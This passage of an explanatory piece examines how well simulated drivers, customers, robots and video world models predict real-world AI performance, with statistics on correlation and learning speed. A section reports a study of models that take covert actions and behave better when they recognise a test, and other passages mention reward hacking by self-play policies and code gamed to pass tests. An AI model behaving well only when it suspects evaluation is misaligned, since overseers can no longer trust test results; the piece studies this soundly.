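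Jiang and colleagues then trained a separate policy against each model, repeating the training three times. To test the policies, they fitted new models of the same kinds to the held-back data (20 motorway recordings and six pairs) and ran every policy against every new model. A policy's score was its average reward across all the new models.

Each measure of realism or variety amounts to advice about which model to train on. The cost of following that advice is its *regret*:

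regret = (best score − score of the policy trained on the recommended model) / (best score − worst score)

A regret of 0 means the measure picked the best model to train on, and 1 means it picked the worst. Most of the measures take each trajectory as a short list of numbers. The researchers computed these lists with a neural network or with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method. They repeated the calculations with different settings, such as the length of the list.

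| Measure | What it rewards | Regret, highway | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, PCA | Same average and spread as the real data | 0.85 in every setting | 1.00 in every setting |
| Coverage, PCA | A simulated example near each real one | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 in every setting |
| Density, PCA | Simulated examples where real ones cluster | 0.01 in most settings, 0.85 in one | 0.07 |
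| Density, neural network | The same | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Average feature mismatch | Same distribution of speeds, lengths and so on | 0.00 | 1.00 |

No measure was a good guide to which model to train on in both tasks and every setting. Selecting by average feature mismatch gave the best driver model to train on but the worst giver. The driver was the MLP, which crashes 63% of the time. The giver was DMP, a model that reproduces recorded movements with some variation and was one of the two that looked most human to the researchers. The best giver to train on was a network whose hand moved nearly three times as jerkily as a person's. DMP doesn't react to the robot, which may partly explain its poor result, but a model that moves the hand along an ellipse doesn't react either, and its regret was only 0.07.

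This is the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues found in models of physics. More surprisingly, when Jiang and colleagues tested policies in traffic that followed the IDM formula, the policy trained in IDM traffic earned an average reward of 26.9, less than the policies trained with either of the other formulas or any of the three networks. So even an engineer who knew exactly how people would behave in the test might do better to train with a different model of their behavior.

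Jiang and colleagues suggest that the crash-prone networks helped policies learn by giving them difficult practice. Policies trained with these networks coped well with the calm drivers, while policies trained with calm drivers did worse among the crash-prone ones. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because training among random drivers produced poor policies. The pattern was weaker for handovers, where the partners have to work together and there is less to gain from coping with a difficult one.

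All of these tests took place in simulation, so no person drove alongside a policy or handed it anything, and the models that stood in for people had the same flaws as those used for training. The average score also favours policies that are used to chaotic driving, since five of the eight test models crash at least 45% of the time. A realism measure's failure to predict such a score is therefore weak evidence against the measure. The IDM result doesn't have this problem, because IDM cars drive sensibly, but it comes from short training runs of 40,000 steps. With more training, the policy trained in IDM traffic might have caught up. Because regret is relative, a value of 1.00 doesn't show how much reward was lost.

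### Waymo's simulated miles

Waymo, which runs a robot taxi service in several American cities, has practised in simulated traffic on a much larger scale. According to Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Waymo reported in 2021 that it had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. By February 2026, when Waymo (2026) announced a new simulator in *The Waymo World Model*, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with no human driver. Waymo now gives the simulated distance only as "billions of miles".

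The new simulator is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces camera images and three-dimensional readings from lidar, a laser sensor. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or replay a real drive with the car making a different decision. The simulator can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Because Genie 3 learned from a vast range of videos, it can generate situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

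Simulation is useful for rare events. An event that happens once in 100 million miles will have happened to Waymo's cars about twice, but a simulator can produce it every minute. Waymo also says that a more efficient version of the simulator can run longer scenes, such as cars negotiating who goes first in a narrow lane.

Realistic video doesn't make simulated people behave realistically. In one of Waymo's examples, the car evades a vehicle driving the wrong way. Whether the manoeuvre would work depends on what the other driver does next. Engineers can set the behaviour of other road users by hand, but then the simulation tests the car against the engineers' guess about how people behave.

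Understanding AI argues that this limits what Waymo can learn from simulation. When the article appeared, Waymo's cars still had trouble with unusual traffic patterns and with directions from police officers and firefighters. The article says these situations are also hard to simulate, because accurately simulating an officer directing traffic would require simulating the officer's brain.

A simulator of traffic officers needs to reproduce their gestures, how long they wait, and what they do when a car misunderstands them. It doesn't need an officer's whole brain, just as a simulator of diffusion doesn't need the angle of the bonds in a water molecule. But nobody knows in advance how much of an officer's thinking these behaviors depend on. For example, an officer who wants a confused car out of the way may invent a gesture on the spot.

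The same article reports that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver. That is good evidence about the cars' safety, but it doesn't show how much the simulated miles contributed, because the cars also learned from millions of real miles. Waymo also used data from those real miles to check and improve its simulator.

### Cars that practise against copies of themselves

Engineers can avoid modelling human drivers by filling the road with copies of the policy they are training. This method, called *self-play*, produced superhuman chess and Go programs. Its main attraction, as *TerraZero* (2026) describes it, is that the traffic improves along with the policy, so the practice gets harder without anyone having to design harder scenarios.

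The largest published attempt, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving and used no human driving data. Its simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At an average of 20 km/h, the training run would amount to about 9,000 years of driving, which one such machine could produce in about nine days.

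The policy beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks. The most surprising result is that it also did better than earlier systems in scenarios recorded from real traffic, even though it had never encountered a human driver. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or about 3 million kilometres at 20 km/h. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

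But those human figures come from real roads, while the policy's results all come from simulators. The policy drove its 17.5 years among simulated drivers that were never drunk or looking at a phone. According to *TerraZero*, Gigaflow also used only artificial maps, and all its vehicles responded to the controls in the same way.

Self-play is riskier for driving than for chess. In chess, a strategy that never loses to a perfect opponent never loses to anyone, but driving depends on conventions, and several can work equally well. Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap from opposite sides of a junction, and copies of a driving policy learn through self-play that the car on the left goes first. The copies will never collide with each other. But if local drivers let the car on the right go first, the policy and a human driver will either enter the gap at the same time or both wait. More self-play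 would not reveal this problem, because the copies all follow the same convention.

Something similar happened in an attempt to build a self-play driving policy for Tartu, Estonia. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that its policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, ignored stop signs, and found ways to collect reward improperly at traffic lights. They learned to choose the correct lane for a turn and to cross junctions without collisions, but fell short of Gigaflow's results on two benchmarks. Driving in real traffic is still a goal for the project.

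*SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. To reduce it, its method rewards the policy for behaving as a model trained on human driving would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also combines self-play with human data. However, a policy kept close to human habits has less freedom to improve on them.

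Self-play may not be necessary. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that trained as the only learner in mixed traffic with versions that also controlled up to ten of the other vehicles. Their average scores across six tests were similar, although the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. Some of the other cars still followed the IDM formula in the self-play versions, so the experiment can't show how well pure self-play would do.

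### Language models as customers

Companies that build AI agents for customer service need simulated people who can talk. They usually give a language model written instructions, such as to return a pair of shoes and ask about a refund. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a customer simulated this way chats with the agent, the agent looks up and changes orders or flights, and a program then checks whether the database ends up in the correct state.

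*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people and kept everything else the same. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose language models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than the human ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of messages from people. People tended to begin vaguely and give details when asked, while the models often gave the name, email address and order number at once. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain or blame the agent, whereas GPT-4o was more than twice as likely as people to suggest another approach. An agent that practises on such simulated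 customers gets little experience of working out what an irritated person wants.

More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models had difficulty following the task instructions. They also tried giving a model a description of how real customers differ from simulated ones. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, and it predicted the agent's success less accurately.

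Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On 115 shopping tasks, GPT-4o as the agent succeeded 67% of the time when one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played the customer and 76% of the time when a later version did. A gap of that size between two agents would look like real progress.

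They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated customer to those it always completed. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design, and with American participants the agent managed 45.2%. That looks close, but only because large errors cancelled:

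| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% |
| All 18 | 50% | 45.2% |

Seshadri and colleagues averaged the absolute gaps across difficulty levels, so that errors in opposite directions wouldn't cancel, and got 15.1 percentage points. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance in how the tasks were sorted. They sorted the tasks using five simulated runs each, and an agent that can complete a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time. The gap on the moderate tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

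The simulated customers also matched some groups of people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the difference in success between the two dialects was nearly 19 points. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would not learn that it was serving some customers much worse.

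Simulated customers can also lead engineers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations but only 24% of the real ones. Failures with real people usually happened because the customer had misunderstood something or left something out. An engineer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy, but real customers would benefit more from an agent that checks what they mean.

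Even the human results are partly simulated, because the participants were paid to play customers and had no real purchase at stake. Someone who is about to lose the price of a flight may be even less patient. The benchmark's criterion for success is also debatable. Zhou and colleagues asked participants how each conversation had gone, and the participants judged 71% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures to be successes. They judged a third of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes.

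Neither study trained an agent on simulated customers and then tested it on people, so the results provide little evidence about whether simulated customers are useful for training. But they are evidence against using simulated customers to predict how an agent will do with real people.

### Practice partners and measuring instruments

A simulator that is too inaccurate to measure how well a policy would perform around real people can still be good for training it. Suppose other drivers cut in front of a car on 1 real trip in 100, but on half of all trips in a simulator full of aggressive drivers. A thousand practice trips in that simulator then include about 500 cut-ins instead of 10, so the policy learns to handle them far sooner.

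The same simulator can also compare two trained policies. Policy A crashes in 2% of cut-ins and never otherwise. Policy B crashes in 1% of cut-ins, but also on 1 in 1,000 ordinary trips, because it sometimes brakes for no reason.

| | Crashes per 10,000 simulated trips | Crashes per 10,000 real trips |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 2 |
| Policy B | 55 | about 11 |

The simulator makes A look nearly twice as dangerous as B, although A is more than five times as safe on real roads. An engineer can correct this by measuring the crash rates for cut-ins and ordinary trips separately, then weighting them by how often each happens on real roads. This requires real data on those frequencies, and it works only if each simulated cut-in unfolds as a real one would.

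The same goes for Waymo's elephants and tornadoes. If the car fails in one of those scenes, engineers learn of a weakness that may be worth fixing, however unlikely the scene. But even if it passes all of them, they still don't know how often it will crash in Phoenix. Likewise, Gigaflow's figure of 17.5 years between incidents applies to traffic made up of simulated drivers.

For customer service, the remedy for training would be to make simulated customers vaguer and more impatient than real ones, since they are now clearer and more patient. For measurement, Zhou and colleagues recommend a compromise to limit costs. Developers can compare many agents using simulated customers, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The developers then report whether the agents still rank in the same order.

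## Whether results in simulation predict results in reality

Robotics researchers check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on the real robot, then comparing the scores, much as Zhou and colleagues recommend for simulated customers. If the simulated scores predict the real ones well, researchers can skip much of the real testing. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 real attempts took 100 hours of human work.

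### Order and level

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. If policy i scores xᵢ in simulation and yᵢ in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the average scores, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores equals 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line. It is near 0 when the simulated scores are little help in predicting the real ones.

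Suppose four policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of real attempts, and in 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is exactly 1, although the simulated rates are 25 percentage points too high on average. A developer could use the simulator to pick the best of the four policies, but not to judge whether the worst is safe to sell, because its simulated success rate is three times its real one.

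A simulator can also give nearly correct scores but rank the policies wrongly. If three policies succeed 48%, 50% and 52% of the time in reality and 52%, 50% and 48% in simulation, no score is off by more than 4 points, but the correlation is −1. Many papers therefore add a measure called *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, MMRV takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. It then averages these differences over all the policies. In this example MMRV is only 3.3 points, because the policies are nearly equal in reality and confusing them does little harm.

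Pooling several tasks can also produce a high correlation between simulated and real success rates even when the simulator ranks the policies wrongly. Suppose that in reality policy A succeeds 82% of the time on an easy task and 22% on a hard one, while policy B succeeds 78% and 18% of the time. The simulator swaps the two policies' scores on both tasks, so it ranks the worse policy first each time. The correlation across the four points is still 0.99, because the simulator reproduces the large difference in difficulty between the tasks.

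### The robots that slid along walls

The 2019 Habitat Challenge, a contest, ranked navigation policies entirely in simulation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested whether such a ranking would hold for a real robot. They put cardboard obstacles in a room in three arrangements, scanned each arrangement in 3D, and ran nine policies in the room and in the scans. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

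The policies' success rates in simulation and in reality had a correlation of only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, and the policies had learned to take shortcuts this way, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched something.

Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with and without sliding and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning off both sliding and random error gave the highest correlation, 0.84. They chose these settings using the same nine policies they reported the result for, so new policies would probably give a lower figure. But they tried only 22 combinations, and sliding was a genuine flaw. With sliding on, three policies scored 0.80 or 0.81 for path efficiency in simulation, but 0.74,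 0.61 and 0.58 on the real robot. With sliding off, their simulated scores were in the same order as their real ones.

### Robot arms

For robot arms, how well simulation predicts reality depends on the experiment's setup as well as the physics. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found that simulated results predicted real ones better when the simulated experiments matched the real ones in details such as the number of demonstrations.

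*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators using the same five policies, nine tabletop tasks and 1,115 real attempts. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. SIMPLER's result is surprising because its developers built it to predict real performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier work in which SIMPLER's rankings matched real ones. A good correlation with one set of policies and tasks evidently doesn't guarantee a good one with another.

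The correlation also varies widely by type of change, which the averages don't show. In VLA-Arena, it was 0.99 when the experimenters reworded the instructions but 0.24 when they changed the lighting or blurred the images. Some of this difference is noise, since each policy had about 45 real attempts per type of change. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, enough to reorder policies with similar success rates.

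Giving the policies a little extra training in REALM raised the average correlation between simulated and real results from 0.79 to 0.88. Without this training, a policy may fail in the simulator just because the images look unfamiliar, which has little to do with how it performs on a real robot. Too much extra training can lower the correlation, because the policies memorise fixed movements.

Other simulators have shown higher correlations. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real attempts, but its results for opening and closing things are less certain because there were fewer real attempts. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *X2Real* (2026) tested one policy across many tasks and found a correlation of 0.96 for general manipulation but 0.74 for all tasks together. In one task, the policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100%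 of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but it moved differently in simulation than in reality, so similar success rates don't guarantee similar behaviour.

### Testing policies inside generated video

Building a simulated copy of each scene takes a lot of work, so researchers have started testing policies in video world models, which generate what the robot's cameras would show after each action. A person or another AI model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. *WorldEval* (2025) reported a strong correlation between results in the world model and real performance, based on over 1,000 real trials.

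*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested eight versions of a robot policy in a video model and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the versions accurately on familiar scenes but understated how often they succeeded. It also predicted which changes to the scene would most reduce the best version's success rate. Extra toys on the table reduced it least, a new background reduced it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up reduced it most. Across these conditions, the correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86. With unfamiliar objects, every version did so badly that it was hard to tell which was best.

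Other video models overstate success. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. One likely cause is that recordings of robots contain mostly successes. The paper's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, though the "real" results in that test came from another simulator. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks too easy. That test compared three policies, with five real attempts per policy on each task. Two unrelated sets of scores would have a correlation above 0.9 by chance about 14% of the time with three policies, but less than 1% of the time with six.

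A video model can also make a good policy look bad. If the object disappears from the video halfway through, a judge that records only success or failure will mark the policy as having failed. *RoboWorld* (2026) therefore has its AI judge score progress from 0 to 5 and give credit for whatever the policy achieved before the video went wrong.

Ma and colleagues compared seven video models to find out what makes one useful for evaluating robots. Attractive, realistic frames mattered less than whether the video kept following the robot's actions over a long attempt. Under their grading scheme, a distorted video with the right outcome scores higher than a convincing one with the wrong outcome.

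The highest correlation, 0.983, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six policies over 90 matched sessions each. But its video model received each session's full sequence of actions in advance, so the comparison only tests whether the model can predict the result of given actions. It leaves out the further errors that arise when a policy reacts to a flawed image by choosing a different action.

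| Study | What it compared | Real attempts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | 9 navigation policies | 405 | 0.18, then 0.84 after tuning |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 5 policies in each of 3 simulators | 1,115 | 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Policies that pick up objects | 752 | 0.96 |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 1 policy under different conditions | Part of over 1,600 | 0.86 |
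| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, with the actions given | 540 | 0.98 |

Companies now sell this kind of prediction as a product. *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (July 2026) describes a simulator from World Labs, which builds world models. The company tested saved versions of several policies on one task, in which a two-armed robot passes a cube from one hand to the other. Each version made 2,000 simulated and 100 real attempts, half of them with the cube in positions outside the training range. World Labs says the simulator preserved the ranking of the policies and showed similar regions of success and failure. However, the company was evaluating its own product, and the text gives neither a correlation nor the number of versions tested. With 50 real attempts in each half, the standard error is again about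 7 points, so the test could confirm only large differences between policies.

### What a correlated simulator is worth

A simulator that gets the level of performance wrong can still reduce the number of real trials needed. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the reduction using control variates, a standard statistical method.

Suppose a robot makes n real attempts, and a simulator repeats each one from the same starting position. Let Ȳ be the average real score and X̄ the average simulated score on those n starts. The simulator also runs a huge number of other starts, with an average score of X̄_all. The estimate of the robot's true average is

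Ȳ − β(X̄ − X̄_all)

The term in brackets shows whether the n starts happened to be easier or harder than usual, and β sets how much to correct for that. If σ_Y and σ_X are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them across attempts, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2βρσ_Xσ_Y + β²σ_X²)/n

This is smallest when β = ρσ_Y/σ_X, where it equals σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. Real trials alone would give σ_Y²/n. The simulator therefore reduces the number of real trials needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²):

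| Correlation ρ | Reduction factor | Real trials that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 20 |

For example, suppose a robot succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, the simulator succeeds in 80 of the same 100, and both succeed in 58. This gives ρ = 0.51 and β = 0.625. If the simulator succeeds only 75% of the time over all starts, the 100 starts were easier than usual, and the estimate falls from 60% to about 57%. The simulator's success rate is 20 points higher than the robot's, but this does no harm because the calculation uses only the difference between the simulator's two averages.

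In this formula, ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes of single attempts by one policy, whereas the paired studies above mostly compare the average scores of different policies. A simulator could get every policy's success rate exactly right and still be no better than chance at predicting which attempts succeed. ρ would then be 0, and the simulator would save no trials. If a policy succeeds half the time in both settings, the simulator has to agree with reality on 85% of attempts to reach ρ = 0.7, and on 95% to reach 0.9.

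Badithela and colleagues measured how many real trials their method saved on a robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects, most of them toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and ρ = 0.72, it saved just over 25% of the real trials, compared with the 52% the formula would allow. With a different policy and ρ = 0.59, it saved just over 20%, compared with 35%. The method saves less partly because it guarantees its margins of error even for small samples, whereas the formula covers only the variance. It also fixes β at 1, which helps only when ρ is above 0.5 if the real and simulated scores vary equally.

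The ρ of 0.59 came from tests with four starting positions, one of which was hard both in simulation and in reality. Without that position, the correlation fell to −0.05. The simulation results separated the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict smaller differences.

Luo and colleagues had better results with driving. They used a simulator that reconstructed scenes from recorded drives to estimate how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and 138 real drives plus simulation gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone, nearly 6 times as many. At that correlation the formula gives a factor of 100, but it assumes unlimited simulation, and they had only 781 extra simulated drives. For a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, the correlation was 0.07, and simulation did not reduce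 the number of real runs needed. Training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but this used up 50 of their 200 paired runs, so the variance of the estimate fell by only about 6%.

All of this applies to averages. A company that wants to estimate how often its car crashes needs to know whether the simulator predicts rare crashes, and a high correlation for ordinary distances is little evidence that it does.

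### Choosing and training by simulated score

A correlation measured on one group of policies may not hold for another. Suppose the simulated and real scores of many policies follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. Among the 10% with the highest simulated scores, the correlation is only about 0.65, because those policies differ less from each other while the simulator's errors are as large as before. Developers usually choose among policies that all score well in simulation, so the lower correlation is often the one that applies.

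Training against the simulator can make its results even less predictive of reality, since policies learn to exploit its errors. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a video model that ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video. Similarly, the underwater vehicle's simulated scores predicted only one of the two policies' failures with the extra weight. Developers can guard against this by repeating the paired test with policies trained in the simulator they want to check.

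### Systems that recognise a test

Language models can also weaken the correlation by detecting that they are in a test and behaving differently. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of OpenAI models trained not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from a user. In tests, the training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this belief itself made covert actions less common, so the rate in real use may have fallen by less. Later that month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often remarked that it was being tested.

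If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, simulated tests can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A misbehaves in 5% of real cases but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate is 1%. Model B misbehaves in 2% of real cases and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 2% and it looks worse than A. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rates more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking. More realistic tests would help only if they removed the clues that the model uses to recognise tests, and developers don't always know what those clues are.

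### Automatic tests and human maintainers

For AI systems that write software, the simulated part is often the evaluation of their code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a system a real bug report and the project's real code, then runs automatic tests to check whether its patch works. In an actual project, the maintainers decide whether to accept a patch, and they also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project.

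METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked maintainers to review patches written by AI systems from 2024 and 2025. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI systems because, unlike human contributors, they couldn't revise a patch after criticism.

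If maintainers rejected half of every system's passing patches, scores of 70% and 60% would become 35% and 30%, and the benchmark would still rank the systems correctly. But the rejection rate can differ between systems. If the first system had learned to satisfy the tests at the expense of everything else, and maintainers rejected 70% of its passing patches, its score would fall to 21%, below the second system's 30%. The second system would then be the better one to use, despite its lower benchmark score.

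## How fast an AI can learn from simulated practice

Testing a robot or reviewing a patch can't be rushed, but simulated practice can run thousands of times faster than real practice. Some people conclude that AI systems will soon master almost any skill within weeks. That depends on how much real practice an AI still needs after it has learned all it can from a simulator.

### Measured speeds

The best-known record comes from a 2017 paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and let it play against itself. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Training ended after nine hours and 44 million games, which would take a person about 5,000 years at one game an hour, day and night. AlphaZero then played Stockfish 100 times, winning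 28 games and losing none.

Part of that speed came from AlphaZero spending 40 milliseconds on each move, so a game of 80 moves took about three seconds. The rest came from running games on 5,000 processors at the same time. On one processor, the same practice would have taken about five years.

OpenAI Five, an AI that learned the video game Dota 2 well enough to beat the world champions, got all its speed from playing many games at once. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that each practice game, played between two teams of five, ran at about half normal speed, because a machine could then run slightly more than twice as many games. OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years of play, or 250 years for each of the 180 days of training. That is about 90,000 times real time, so at half speed roughly 180,000 games must have been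 running at once.

Those 180 days of training took ten months, because the team had to restart and undo some of it. The game's publisher also kept releasing new versions, and the researchers kept changing their own code, so they had to transfer the network's skills to a changed game or program more than twenty times. They switched to one new version eight days before the match against the champions.

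Simulators now produce much more practice per machine. On a single machine, the driving simulator Gigaflow produces about four times as much experience per hour as all of OpenAI Five's machines combined, although simulating a few cars takes far less computing than simulating a game of Dota 2.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for two models of humanoid robot in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. They simulated thousands of robots at once on rough ground, varying mass and friction and frequently pushing the robots. Simulating rough ground is slow, so they chose learning methods that reuse old experience. The policies worked on the real robots. With four processors, they also trained a policy that controlled a real humanoid through a dance of more than two minutes.

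Training a walking policy can take hours instead of minutes. *RuN* (2025), which aimed for a more natural gait at up to 2.5 metres per second, reports about eight hours of training on the same model of processor.

For driving, *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) reports 3 billion steps in about 80 hours. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that draws what each car's camera would see and still produces 50,000 steps a second.

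| System | Practice | Training time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 44 million games of chess | 9 hours | 5,000 processors for playing, 64 for learning |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years of Dota 2 | 180 days | Up to 1,536 graphics processors for learning, plus the machines that ran the games |
| Seo and colleagues | Walking, with thousands of robots at once | 15 minutes | 1 graphics processor |
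| *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* | 3 billion steps of motorway driving | 80 hours | 2 graphics processors |
| *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* | Driving from images, at 50,000 steps a second | Varies | 1 graphics processor |

These speeds don't measure how useful the practice is. *TerraZero* says that driving simulators fast enough for this kind of training have lacked the fidelity for skills to transfer, while detailed ones have been orders of magnitude too slow. It claims to offer both speed and fidelity, but leaves tests on physical vehicles to future work. The motorway policy's real-world test used 512 recorded scenes of ten seconds each. For Gigapixel, the researchers kept the planning part of the policy and used real sensor data to retrain only the part that interprets images. This makes sense if the simulated cars behave realistically and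 only the images are wrong.

### The limit that real trials set

Suppose that a share f of the practice for some skill has to happen in the real world, at real speed, and a simulator runs the rest S times faster. Compared with doing everything in the real world, learning speeds up by a factor of

1 / ( f + (1 − f)/S )

With f = 5% and S = 1,000, this comes to 19.6. The factor can't exceed 1/f, which is 20 here, however fast the simulator gets. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program.

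| Share of real practice, f | Simulator 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 999 |

At f = 5%, a simulator a thousand times faster than the one we already have adds almost nothing, while halving f nearly doubles the gain. The formula treats an hour of simulated practice as worth an hour of real practice, which is generous. But if it takes ten simulated hours to learn as much as in one real hour, S merely falls from 1,000 to 100, and the factor drops from 19.6 to 16.8. So a fast but inaccurate simulator does most of its damage by leaving more for the real world to teach. (The fixed-budget trade-off between a cheap simulator and a detailed one is a separate matter, because it concerns computing, not time.)

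The walking robots are an example of this limit. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team trains a policy, tries it on the robot, corrects what the simulator got wrong and trains again, until the policy is reliable. Suppose this takes ten rounds, each with two hours of real testing and repairs. The project takes 100 hours if training takes eight hours per round, and 22.5 hours if it takes 15 minutes. Making training 32 times faster therefore makes the whole project only 4.4 times faster.

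The value of f rises with the number of things the simulator gets wrong and falls when the AI learns more from each real trial. It also depends on how long a trial takes, how soon the result is known, and whether many trials can run at once. Ten robots can do ten independent trials in the time of one, which in effect divides f by ten, but extra robots don't help when each trial depends on the result of the last.

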